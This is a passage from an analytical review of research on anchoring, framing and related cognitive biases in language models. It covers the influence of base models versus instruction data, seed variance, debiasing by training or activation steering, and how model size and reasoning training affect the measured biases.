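The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if models are no nearer to their own group than to the other. The researchers repeated the test with 6,000 scores per model, from 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases.

| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
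| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model predicts a model's pattern of biases better than the finetuning dataset does, but neither predicts it strongly. Across 32 bias scores per model, models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base. Models finetuned on different instruction data were 4% further apart than models finetuned on the same data. Still, an algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without knowing their origin separated them by base model, with two exceptions.

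To test significance, Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100 times and checked whether the real grouping beat 95% of the shuffles. Grouping by base model passed in both versions, but grouping by instruction data passed only with the scenario scores. The shuffles are probably too easy to beat, because they usually split up the three models that differ only in their seed, while both real groupings keep them together. The comparison between base model and instruction data is still fair, because both groupings have this advantage.

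### The scores for anchoring and framing

The appendix gives every model's scores. The anchoring and framing scores are below, along with the scores of the two versions that the original developers finetuned in full.

| Model | Anchoring, by seed | Mean | Framing, by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo on Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 |
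| T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 |
| T5 on Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 |
| OLMo, developers' version | one model | 0.06 | one model | 0.35 |
| Flan-T5 | one model | 0.33 | one model | 0.44 |

The framing scores of the 12 cross-tuned models seem to be strong evidence for the influence of pretraining. Every OLMo model scored higher than every T5 model. The average gap between OLMo and T5 was 0.38, the largest for any of the 32 biases, while the gap between the datasets was only 0.04. For anchoring, the gap was 0.11 between OLMo and T5 and zero between the datasets, but the OLMo and T5 scores overlap.

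The fully finetuned models don't fit this pattern. Flan-T5 scored 0.44 on framing, higher than OLMo's 0.35 and four times the average of the T5 models finetuned on Flan with LoRA. Its anchoring score was also about twice theirs. The 0.33 difference in framing is almost as large as the gap between the bases. It could come from the 15 million examples, from full finetuning or partly from an unusual seed. Comparing two datasets under light finetuning may understate how much finetuning can change these scores.

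Not every bias followed the base model. Models finetuned on Flan averaged 0.18 on negativity bias (giving too much weight to negative information), while those finetuned on Tulu-2 averaged −0.20. That gap is as large as the one between the base models on framing, although the scores varied a lot between seeds.

### How much the seed matters

Itzhak and colleagues treated a score as neutral if it was within 0.088 of zero. They based this threshold on 1,000 answers per condition and the largest possible standard deviation, 1:

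1.96 · √(2 · 1² / 1000) ≈ 0.088

The threshold accounts for the limited number of test prompts but not for the randomness of training. OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2 had a framing score of 0.32 with one seed and 0.66 with another, a difference almost four times the threshold. Its status-quo bias scores with three seeds were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so the direction of the bias also depended on the seed.

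Across the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averaged roughly 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the base model and dataset. For framing it reached 0.18. If that figure is right, two models that differ only in their seed will have framing scores about 0.20 apart on average. Overall MMLU accuracy hardly varied between seeds, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed these differences in bias.

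Averaging over seeds helps, but three is a small number of seeds. The LoRA models' average scores correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

This is a problem for most comparisons of base and finetuned models, which use a single finetuned version of each base. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 in a bias score can be highly significant across prompts and still disappear if someone repeats the training.

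### Does this contradict amplification?

On the paper's project page, Itzhak and colleagues state that the biases are "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". The clustering test cannot establish this, because it compares finetuned models only with one another. Suppose finetuning adds 0.3 to every bias score of every model. The difference between two models with scores x and y remains the same:

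(x + 0.3) − (y + 0.3) = x − y

The silhouette scores would therefore be the same whether finetuning had added 0.3 to every bias score or changed none of them. They show which factor better predicts the differences between finetuned models, but we also need the base model's bias score to tell whether finetuning strengthened a bias. The paper gives base scores only for the certainty effect and belief bias, so it leaves open whether finetuning raised or lowered anchoring and framing in these models. Its results are compatible with the amplification reported in *Instructed to Bias*.

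Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates hidden biases, which finetuning then reveals. This is plausible, and they cite earlier work in which finetuning on only 1,000 examples brought out strong capabilities. But the clustering would look much the same if finetuning created the biases and the base model influenced which ones it created.

The available base scores suggest that finetuning can move a bias either way. T5's scores for these biases all rose, as *Instructed to Bias* had reported. In the developers' version of OLMo, belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53 on invalid arguments but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 on valid ones. The certainty effect also fell, from 0.00 to −0.13. A negative score means a bias in the opposite direction to people's, so −0.32 is not an improvement on 0.04.

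The fall in the certainty effect is weak evidence, because when Itzhak and colleagues finetuned OLMo on the same dataset with three seeds, they got −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, which average about zero. The result for valid arguments is firmer, since all six cross-tuned OLMo models scored negative and all six T5 models scored positive. The base model seems to have determined the direction of this bias under both datasets. The base models themselves scored near zero, but this could be the result of guessing, since neither did much better than chance on MMLU.

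### What else the base models differ in

T5 and OLMo differ in more than their pretraining in this experiment. T5 uses one part of its network to read the prompt and another to write the answer, while OLMo uses a single network for both. T5 is also larger, and it was finetuned for about 16,000 steps, compared with 5,500 for OLMo. Any of these differences could make models with the same base resemble each other, and two base models are too few to separate their effects. LoRA may add to the resemblance because it leaves the original weights frozen.

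Itzhak and colleagues checked their result on six models that other teams had built by fully finetuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These two base models are much more alike in size and architecture than those in the original experiment. The finetuned models still clustered more by base model (silhouette score 0.096) than by instruction data (0.014), so the pattern held without LoRA.

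The check covers only six models, though. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division has a one-in-ten chance of coming up at random. The grouping by base also coincides with a grouping by who did the finetuning, because one team finetuned all three Mistral models and two other teams finetuned the Llama-2 models.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. For general-purpose instruction data, the choice of base model seems to affect the pattern of biases more than the choice of dataset does. Neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was meant to reduce biases, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training designed to do so would work.

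### Finetuning against anchoring

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* appears to be the only published work that finetunes models specifically to reduce anchoring. It uses LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the models' own answers to questions without anchors. It then counts how many of 60 higher-or-lower questions and 40 questions with an irrelevant number still produce a clear anchoring effect.

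| Model | Higher-or-lower, before → after | Irrelevant number, before → after | All questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% → 38.3% | 29.0% → 25.0% | 34.7% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% → 43.3% | 35.0% → 27.5% | 40.0% → 37.0% |

This looks like a failure, but the scoring hides part of any improvement. According to the appendix, the researchers retested only the questions they had kept out of training. For the training questions they reused the old results, then combined the two sets. If 20 of the 100 questions were new, for example, a fall of 3 points overall would mean a fall of 15 points on the new ones. The paper doesn't give the size of the split. (The caption of the results table says that the figures cover only the test questions, but they fit the full set of 60 and 40.)

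The experiment therefore does not show whether the training carries over to new questions. It was also small, with fewer than 100 questions available for training, and the researchers did not report whether the training affected the models' general accuracy.

### Making a misleading cue worthless

There is more evidence on a related problem, in which the prompt claims that most people chose a particular answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) that models learn to follow such cues because the cues often point to answers that earn a reward. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train models on questions where the claimed majority answer was right exactly half the time, so following it gained nothing on average.

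The reward also included a bonus for answering correctly when the majority cue was wrong, and an equal penalty for following that cue. Agreeing with a correct majority earned only the usual reward for a correct answer, because a bonus there could have taught the model to follow the majority.

Wang and colleagues report that their training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B under misleading cues from 70.1% to 83.3%. Their validation results, from 246 two-option questions, allow a comparison with supervised finetuning on the same data. The training used only majority claims, so expert claims and distracting information were new to the model.

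| Misleading cue | Before | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Majority claim | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Expert claim | 60.5% | 60.2% | 74.0% |
| Distracting information | 45.9% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy in every row, but some of the gain came from the model getting better at the questions. Compared with no cue, a false majority claim lowered accuracy by 2.9 points before training and by 12.1 points afterward, so on these questions the model had not become more independent of the one cue it was trained to ignore. The result for distracting information is more encouraging, as it lowered accuracy by 20.3 points before training and 6.9 points afterward.

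Supervised finetuning did as well or better on two of the three cues but didn't help against expert claims. It also lowered the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy without cues from 68.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing, while reinforcement learning raised it to 77.1%.

The same approach could work for anchoring. A trainer could put random numbers before questions, half of them too high and half too low, and reward accurate estimates. The training would also need some numbers from reliable sources, or the model might learn to ignore good advice. Jhang's comparison of random and sourced numbers would show whether this had happened.

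### Rewarding consistency between two versions

The natural way to reduce framing effects is to train on both versions of a question together, but reinforcement learning usually doesn't do this. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the average for that prompt more likely. This method never compares answers to the gain frame with answers to the loss frame, so the model isn't penalised for recommending different things in the two frames.

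Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied this problem with prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between paired prompts. They added a penalty based on the average reward for each version:

penalty = ½ · (average reward, version 1 − average reward, version 2)²

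The reward model's scores may also depend on the demographic words, so in their final method Demir and colleagues swap those words in the answers and score both sets under the same prompt. Using about 2,500 pairs of prompts, they report that the method reduced the differences and preserved overall quality. The trained models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant.

This penalty would probably not be enough to prevent framing effects. In the museum item, a model could argue well for the sure plan in the gain frame and equally well for the gamble in the loss frame. Both answers would earn the same reward, so the penalty would be zero even though the recommendation had changed. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) has a similar limitation. It rewards answers to equivalent prompts for having similar entropy,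 which it uses to measure how much information they contain, but opposite recommendations can contain the same amount of information.

Demir and colleagues also tried penalising differences in next-token probabilities between the two prompts. This would detect a change of recommendation, but it also penalises harmless differences in wording. For framing, comparing the probability of the sure option in each frame would be simpler, because the test already defines what should stay the same.

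*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes the RLHF objective so that biased judgments by the people who rate responses have less influence. *DeFrame* (2026) rewrites the prompt in the opposite frame, generates guidelines and has the model revise its first answer, all without training.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on matched gain and loss frames and then tested it on new ones.

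### Changing the model's internal activations

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce biases without retraining. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for prompts that advised trusting a mental shortcut and for prompts that advised questioning it. The difference between the two averages, v, is supposed to represent the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering, a technique known as activation steering:

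new activations = old activations − α · v

A larger α makes the intervention stronger. Huang and colleagues report that steering reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They steered anchoring and framing together with 28 other judgment biases, so neither has a separate result. The average reduction for the whole group was 27.9%.

Their control experiment makes it doubtful that v represents a bias. With α at 1.5, subtracting v lowered the judgment bias score by 0.121 in Llama and 0.120 in Qwen, while subtracting random directions lowered it by 0.111 and 0.123. Across four groups of biases and two models, v never did significantly better than a random direction, although its average effect was slightly larger.

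The scoring may explain why random disturbance lowers bias scores. An answer to a judgment item counts as biased if it differs from the control answer, so a model too disrupted to use the prompt may give the same answer to both versions and score zero. In an early trial with stronger steering, bias scores reached zero for both models. Accuracy on simple questions fell from 100% to 6.7% with α at 0.5, and to zero with α at 1 or more, though Qwen did better in a later test.

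The paper's claim that Llama kept its capabilities is also based on much weaker steering than Llama's best result for judgment biases. That result used an α of 2.6, but the researchers ran the 25 capability benchmarks with an α of 0.1. At that strength, Llama's average benchmark score hardly changed, but its bias score fell by only 0.062. The researchers tested Qwen with an α of 2.2 for judgment biases, and its average benchmark score fell by 19 percentage points.

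A plain instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts increased matches with the control answer from 17.7% to 24.3% of framing items, but reduced matches by 4.4 percentage points across all 30 judgment biases.

Any attempt to reduce framing effects, by training or by steering, should also be tested on pairs of questions where the answer ought to change. If the sure plan in the museum item saves 450 crates instead of 200, a model that previously preferred the gamble should usually switch to the sure plan. A model that no longer responds to the frame has improved only if it still responds to the number of crates, since otherwise it is ignoring relevant information in the question.

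## Model size and reasoning training

Training models against anchoring and framing would be unnecessary if both effects faded as models grew larger or learned to reason. An early experiment on a different kind of error suggested that they could fade. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models and several hundred people trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills its cave after 60 days, how many days did it take to fill half the cave? The tempting answer is 30, but the correct answer is 59.

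| Respondent | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest early models rarely made the tempting error, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The error became common in the larger GPT-3 models and then nearly disappeared in the chat models. A bias that depends on understanding the question can therefore rise with ability before it falls.

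Written reasoning explains part of the drop. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting errors from 80% to 29%, but it got only 28% of the questions right because it made more errors of other kinds. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers told it not to explain its answers. But these questions test neither anchoring nor framing, and unlike many anchoring and framing questions, each has an answer that a model can calculate.

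### Two benchmarks that disagree about size

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, from 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters, and found no clear relation between model size and bias. The average bias score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, but these averages appear to include a simulated model that picks options at random. Without it, the anchoring average is 0.41. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family.

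| Family | Sizes | Anchoring | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B → 3B | 0.15 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 0.46 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B → 27B | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Mistral | Small → Large | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| WizardLM-2 | 7B → 8x22B | −0.05 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.49 |

The larger model was more anchored in four of the five families, but less sensitive to framing in three of the five. The 405B version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.40 on anchoring, so the scores in that family rise and then fall as model size increases.

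The claim about size is based on a different measure, the average absolute score over all 30 biases. The 20 models all scored between 0.32 and 0.41, while the random model scored 0.54 because its answers often differ between control and treatment. This average counts inconsistency as bias, so it could hide a relation between model size and how far answers shift in the direction seen in people.

Knipper and colleagues analyzed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and reached the opposite conclusion. Their resistance score, the share of answers that are not biased, rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 series.

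| Qwen2.5 model | Anchoring resistance | Framing resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.563 | 0.296 |
| 1.5B | 0.559 | 0.132 |
| 3B | 0.562 | 0.348 |
| 7B | 0.580 | 0.358 |
| 14B | 0.703 | 0.365 |
| 32B | 0.723 | 0.602 |
| 72B | 0.761 | 0.558 |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that resistance grows with model size up to about 32 billion parameters and then levels off. The levelling off is less certain than the rise, because few of the models they tested are known to be larger than that and the developers of the closed models don't publish sizes. The paper's most quotable figure is also unclear, because larger models can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases according to the abstract, but by up to 39.5% according to the conclusion.

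### Why the benchmarks disagree

Nine models appear in both benchmarks, and the correlation between their two sets of scores is about 0.1 for anchoring and 0.2 for framing. It should be strongly negative, because one benchmark scores bias and the other scores resistance to bias. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two benchmarks don't seem to measure the same thing.

The difference in questions is the most likely reason. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, someone reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and wonders how many people live in Florida. The population is over 20 million, so an answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. A model that knows the population will pass, and larger models tend to know more facts. The test has no control prompt to show what a failing model would have answered without the anchor. Malberg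 and colleagues ask how much of a budget to allocate, which a model can't answer by knowing more facts.

The same applies to framing. In the surgeon item, a model has to put a death rate and a success rate on the same scale, and more capable models should be better at this. If so, larger models may have improved on questions with a correct answer without becoming harder to sway on questions without one.

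Scoring adds to the disagreement. Knipper and colleagues count an unrelated answer as unbiased, which favours models too weak to follow the question. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.643 for anchoring resistance, well above the 3B version (0.535) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.542). Gemma 3 1B also scored higher than Gemma 3 12B (0.651 against 0.613). In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the smallest Llama's many missing answers may also have made it look less biased than it is.

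The two teams also identify the model's choice differently. Malberg and colleagues ask the model to extract the choice from its own response, which a weak model may fail to do. Knipper and colleagues use a program that searches the response for text resembling each option and checks whether the surrounding words are positive or negative. It could misread a response that discusses one option at length before choosing another.

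Prompt detail probably matters less. Knipper and colleagues wrote each prompt at five levels of detail, some of which included a request for an objective or accurate answer. Across the levels, average anchoring resistance stayed between 0.611 and 0.649, while framing resistance ranged from 0.473 to 0.561.

A benchmark can also make stronger models look more biased. On Lou and Sun's forecasting questions, the stronger GPT models followed the anchors more consistently than GPT-3.5 did.

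### Size or training?

Released models of different sizes often also differ in training data and post-training. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but came out later with different post-training. Knipper and colleagues measured its framing resistance at 0.697, compared with 0.590 for the older model, but its anchoring resistance was slightly lower. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.790 on framing, while Qwen2.5-72B, with three times as many, scored 0.558.

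The same results let readers compare ordinary chat models with distilled models of roughly the same size, which DeepSeek finetuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Family and size | Anchoring resistance, ordinary → distilled | Framing resistance, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.559 → 0.493 | 0.132 → 0.355 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.580 → 0.613 | 0.358 → 0.686 |
| Llama 8B | 0.542 → 0.551 | 0.415 → 0.705 |
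| Qwen 14B | 0.703 → 0.690 | 0.365 → 0.826 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.723 → 0.728 | 0.602 → 0.865 |
| Llama 70B | 0.650 → 0.624 | 0.697 → 0.717 |

The distilled model resisted framing better in all six pairs, by 0.26 on average, but its resistance to anchoring was about the same. Knipper and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models improved mainly on framing. This fits the explanation based on question type, because writing out the steps helps a model convert a death rate into a survival rate but doesn't supply Florida's population.

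The pairs are not perfectly matched. For example, the two smallest distilled Qwen models come from base models specialised in mathematics. Even so, the table shows that attributing all differences between large and small models to size would be misleading. The Qwen2.5 series is better evidence about size because its models belong to one generation, although a developer may still adjust the training for each size. A clean test would compare models of several sizes trained on the same data and given the same post-training.

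### Anchoring in eleven models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also reports that anchoring is milder in larger models and mildest in reasoning models. The table gives the anchoring index for questions that first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. The other columns give the share of questions that produced a clear anchoring effect.

| Model | Anchoring index | Higher-or-lower questions | Irrelevant number |
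|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
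| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The trend is clearest for irrelevant numbers, where the share falls from over 60% in the two smallest models to 15% or less in GPT-4o and the two reasoning models. The small models' indices are less reliable because they rest on fewer questions. The researchers dropped any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in either condition, and the percentages imply that this left only 2 of the 60 higher-or-lower questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fewer than 30 for Phi-3.5-mini and Falcon3-7B.

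The measures may also exaggerate the trend. For irrelevant numbers, the researchers compare each anchored answer with an unanchored one:

relative error = average of |anchored answer − unanchored answer| / unanchored answer

A question counts as anchored if this error exceeds 0.2 and the difference between the two sets of answers is statistically significant. The error ignores direction, and two samples from an unsure model would differ even without an anchor, so a model that gives steadier answers will score better even if it is no better at ignoring the slot machine. The anchoring index here is also an absolute value, so it counts movement away from the anchors as anchoring.

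The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because both reasoning models are very large and the researchers didn't test them with reasoning switched off or alongside matched conversational models. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to help write the questions.

### Where the anchor acts inside a model

The same researchers used causal tracing to study the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with part of the input corrupted, and then restored the original internal values at one token and one layer at a time. If restoring a value brings back the original answer, the information at that point matters to the answer.

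On ten questions where the model was anchored, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly before the middle of the model's 32 layers. They mattered no more than the words naming the question's subject, and the model's own "higher" or "lower" answer had hardly any influence. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect and that reasoning can weaken it by adding other information.

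The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Later layers may have copied the anchor's influence to other tokens. Restoring the anchor's own token would then no longer have an effect, even though the influence remained. The experiment also covers only one conversational model, so it can't show what reasoning training changes.

The researchers checked how often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its reasoning. It did so more often on questions where the anchor influenced its answer. This is only a correlation, and the model may mention the anchor because it is relying on it.

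Besides the finetuning covered in the previous section, they tried several other remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of all questions that still produced a clear anchoring effect.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
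| Contrasting the last layer with a low layer | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a high layer | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last remedy made a large difference, and only for Llama. It prompts the model to set out a standard for rethinking the question and then answer with that standard in mind. For higher-or-lower questions, the share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. For irrelevant numbers, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen. If extra reasoning simply diluted anchors, it should have helped with both kinds of question.

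### Gains and losses in reasoning models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and conversational models on risky choices. They tested 20 models, counting six intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, and 360 people in the United States. The experiment used three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 / $32.64 |
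| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 / $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 / $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. The options appeared in both orders, and the models answered each prompt ten times. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, nearly always chose the option with the better average payoff. Their choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those of a perfect payoff maximiser. That correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the average payoff. No leading model's choices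 closely resembled people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and theirs.

Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain-loss framing, while reasoning models are not. This is not framing in the sense of the disease problem, because winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes. A person may reasonably want to avoid risk in both cases. Their measure is

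frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(A, gain version) − (1 − P(A, loss version))|

It is highest when a model's preferences reverse exactly as gains become losses. The table shows it for five ways of answering the second pair.

| Way of choosing | Chooses the gamble, gains | Chooses the gamble, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Caution with gains, gambling with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
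| Caution in both versions | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always the first option, with the gamble listed first | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row, which is the pattern prospect theory predicts for people, gets a perfect score, and so does choosing at random. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed less influenced by gains and losses than conversational models were. This formula would explain that result, because the answers of 360 people with different preferences can average out near 50%, which makes the group look consistent.

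The formula also gives a low score to any model that prefers whichever option comes first, unless the two orders are averaged beforehand. Option order strongly influenced the conversational models, so part of their apparent sensitivity to framing may be a position preference. The evidence is firmer that reasoning models calculated the average payoff in both versions and chose accordingly.

That skill may not prevent framing effects when there is no payoff to calculate. In Zhang and colleagues' advice experiment, where most scenarios left out what the user could gain or lose, the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations between equivalent frames about a third of the time.

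### Which part of the training is responsible?

Ge and colleagues compared three pairs of open models of the same size, one conversational and one trained for mathematics or reasoning. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. One of its parameters, decisiveness, is near zero when a model chooses at random and reaches the researchers' upper limit of 1,000 when it always picks the option it values more. The table gives decisiveness for gains and losses when the prompt stated the odds.

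| Pair | Conversational, gains / losses | Mathematics or reasoning, gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The model trained for mathematics or reasoning was more decisive in every pair, and its choices were closer to the best average payoff. Since both models in a pair are the same size, training must explain most of the difference. Size had less influence. Larger models tended to resemble both the payoff maximiser and people somewhat more closely, but Olmo 3 Think had almost the same results at 7B and 32B when the prompt stated the odds.

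In Olmo 3, the difference appears by the end of supervised finetuning. At that point, the 7B Think model had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, compared with 309 and 130 for the Instruct model. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little. Olmo's developers had started the Instruct model's supervised finetuning from the Think model that had just completed its own, so the conversational examples seem to have undone some of the effect of the reasoning examples.

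Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that supervised finetuning is the main source of the difference. But on prompts with past payoffs, the 7B Think model's decisiveness was only 22 for gains and 11 for losses after supervised finetuning, then rose to 1,000 and 824 after preference training. Supervised finetuning may be enough to make the model decisive when the prompt states the odds, but not when the model has to estimate them.

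Those prompts also made every leading model's choices less like a payoff maximiser's and more like people's. The shift was moderate in the leading reasoning models, but large in conversational models and most open reasoning models. A developer who tests a model only on stated odds may therefore overestimate how well it will handle a table of past results.

Asking conversational models to explain their choices did not make them behave like reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to the best average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards, whereas reasoning models work through the problem before they answer. The researchers would have to let conversational models calculate before answering to separate the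 effect of training from the effect of having time to calculate.

### Anchors in price negotiations

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in a task closer to real use. Two copies of a model negotiated the price of each of 161 products from online classified adverts, twice in each condition. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

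The researchers scored the buyer 1 if it paid its target price, 0 if it paid the highest acceptable price, and below 0 if it paid more. They set the highest acceptable price only for scoring and did not tell the models what it was.

| Model | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer warned as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
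| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

All four models did worse as buyers when the seller opened high, and the warning recovered only part of the loss. Takenami and colleagues then kept the same seller and used the reasoning models o1 and QwQ-32B as buyers. They report that these were less susceptible to high opening prices.

An opening price is relevant information, though, and the seller's instruction may have made the seller a tougher negotiator throughout. The effect may also come from bargaining habits. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a correlation of 0.716 between the first and final prices in GPT-4's negotiations, and also found that both sides tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers. A buyer with that habit will raise its next offer by $10 if the seller opens $20 higher, even if its opinion of the product's value hasn't changed. Reasoning models might do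 better only because they abandon this habit.

### Does longer reasoning help?

If reasoning reduces anchoring and framing effects, more of it might reduce them further. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Four reasoning models answered with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Kraishan compared each with either the same model without reasoning or a conversational model from the same family.

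The limits did not work as intended. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models actually used on average.

| Model | Reasoning off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the token limit hardly changed how long three of the four models reasoned, so Kraishan analysed how many tokens each model used, not the limit. Reporting only the limits would have given the false impression that Kraishan had tested eight times as much reasoning.

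Longer reasoning did not measurably reduce the anchoring or framing effect, or any of the other four biases. Over all 30 items, the average absolute bias score was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without it, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely on items like these. Five items each for anchoring and framing are too few to rule out a moderate benefit on either one. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

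The anchoring score averaged 0.163 and was positive in all seven models. It isn't comparable with the 0.39 reported by Malberg and colleagues, because Kraishan divides the shift by the length of the answer scale. The framing score averaged −0.336, which Kraishan interprets as a reversal of the human effect. Kraishan lists the newer models, the repeated sampling and the small selection of items as possible reasons.

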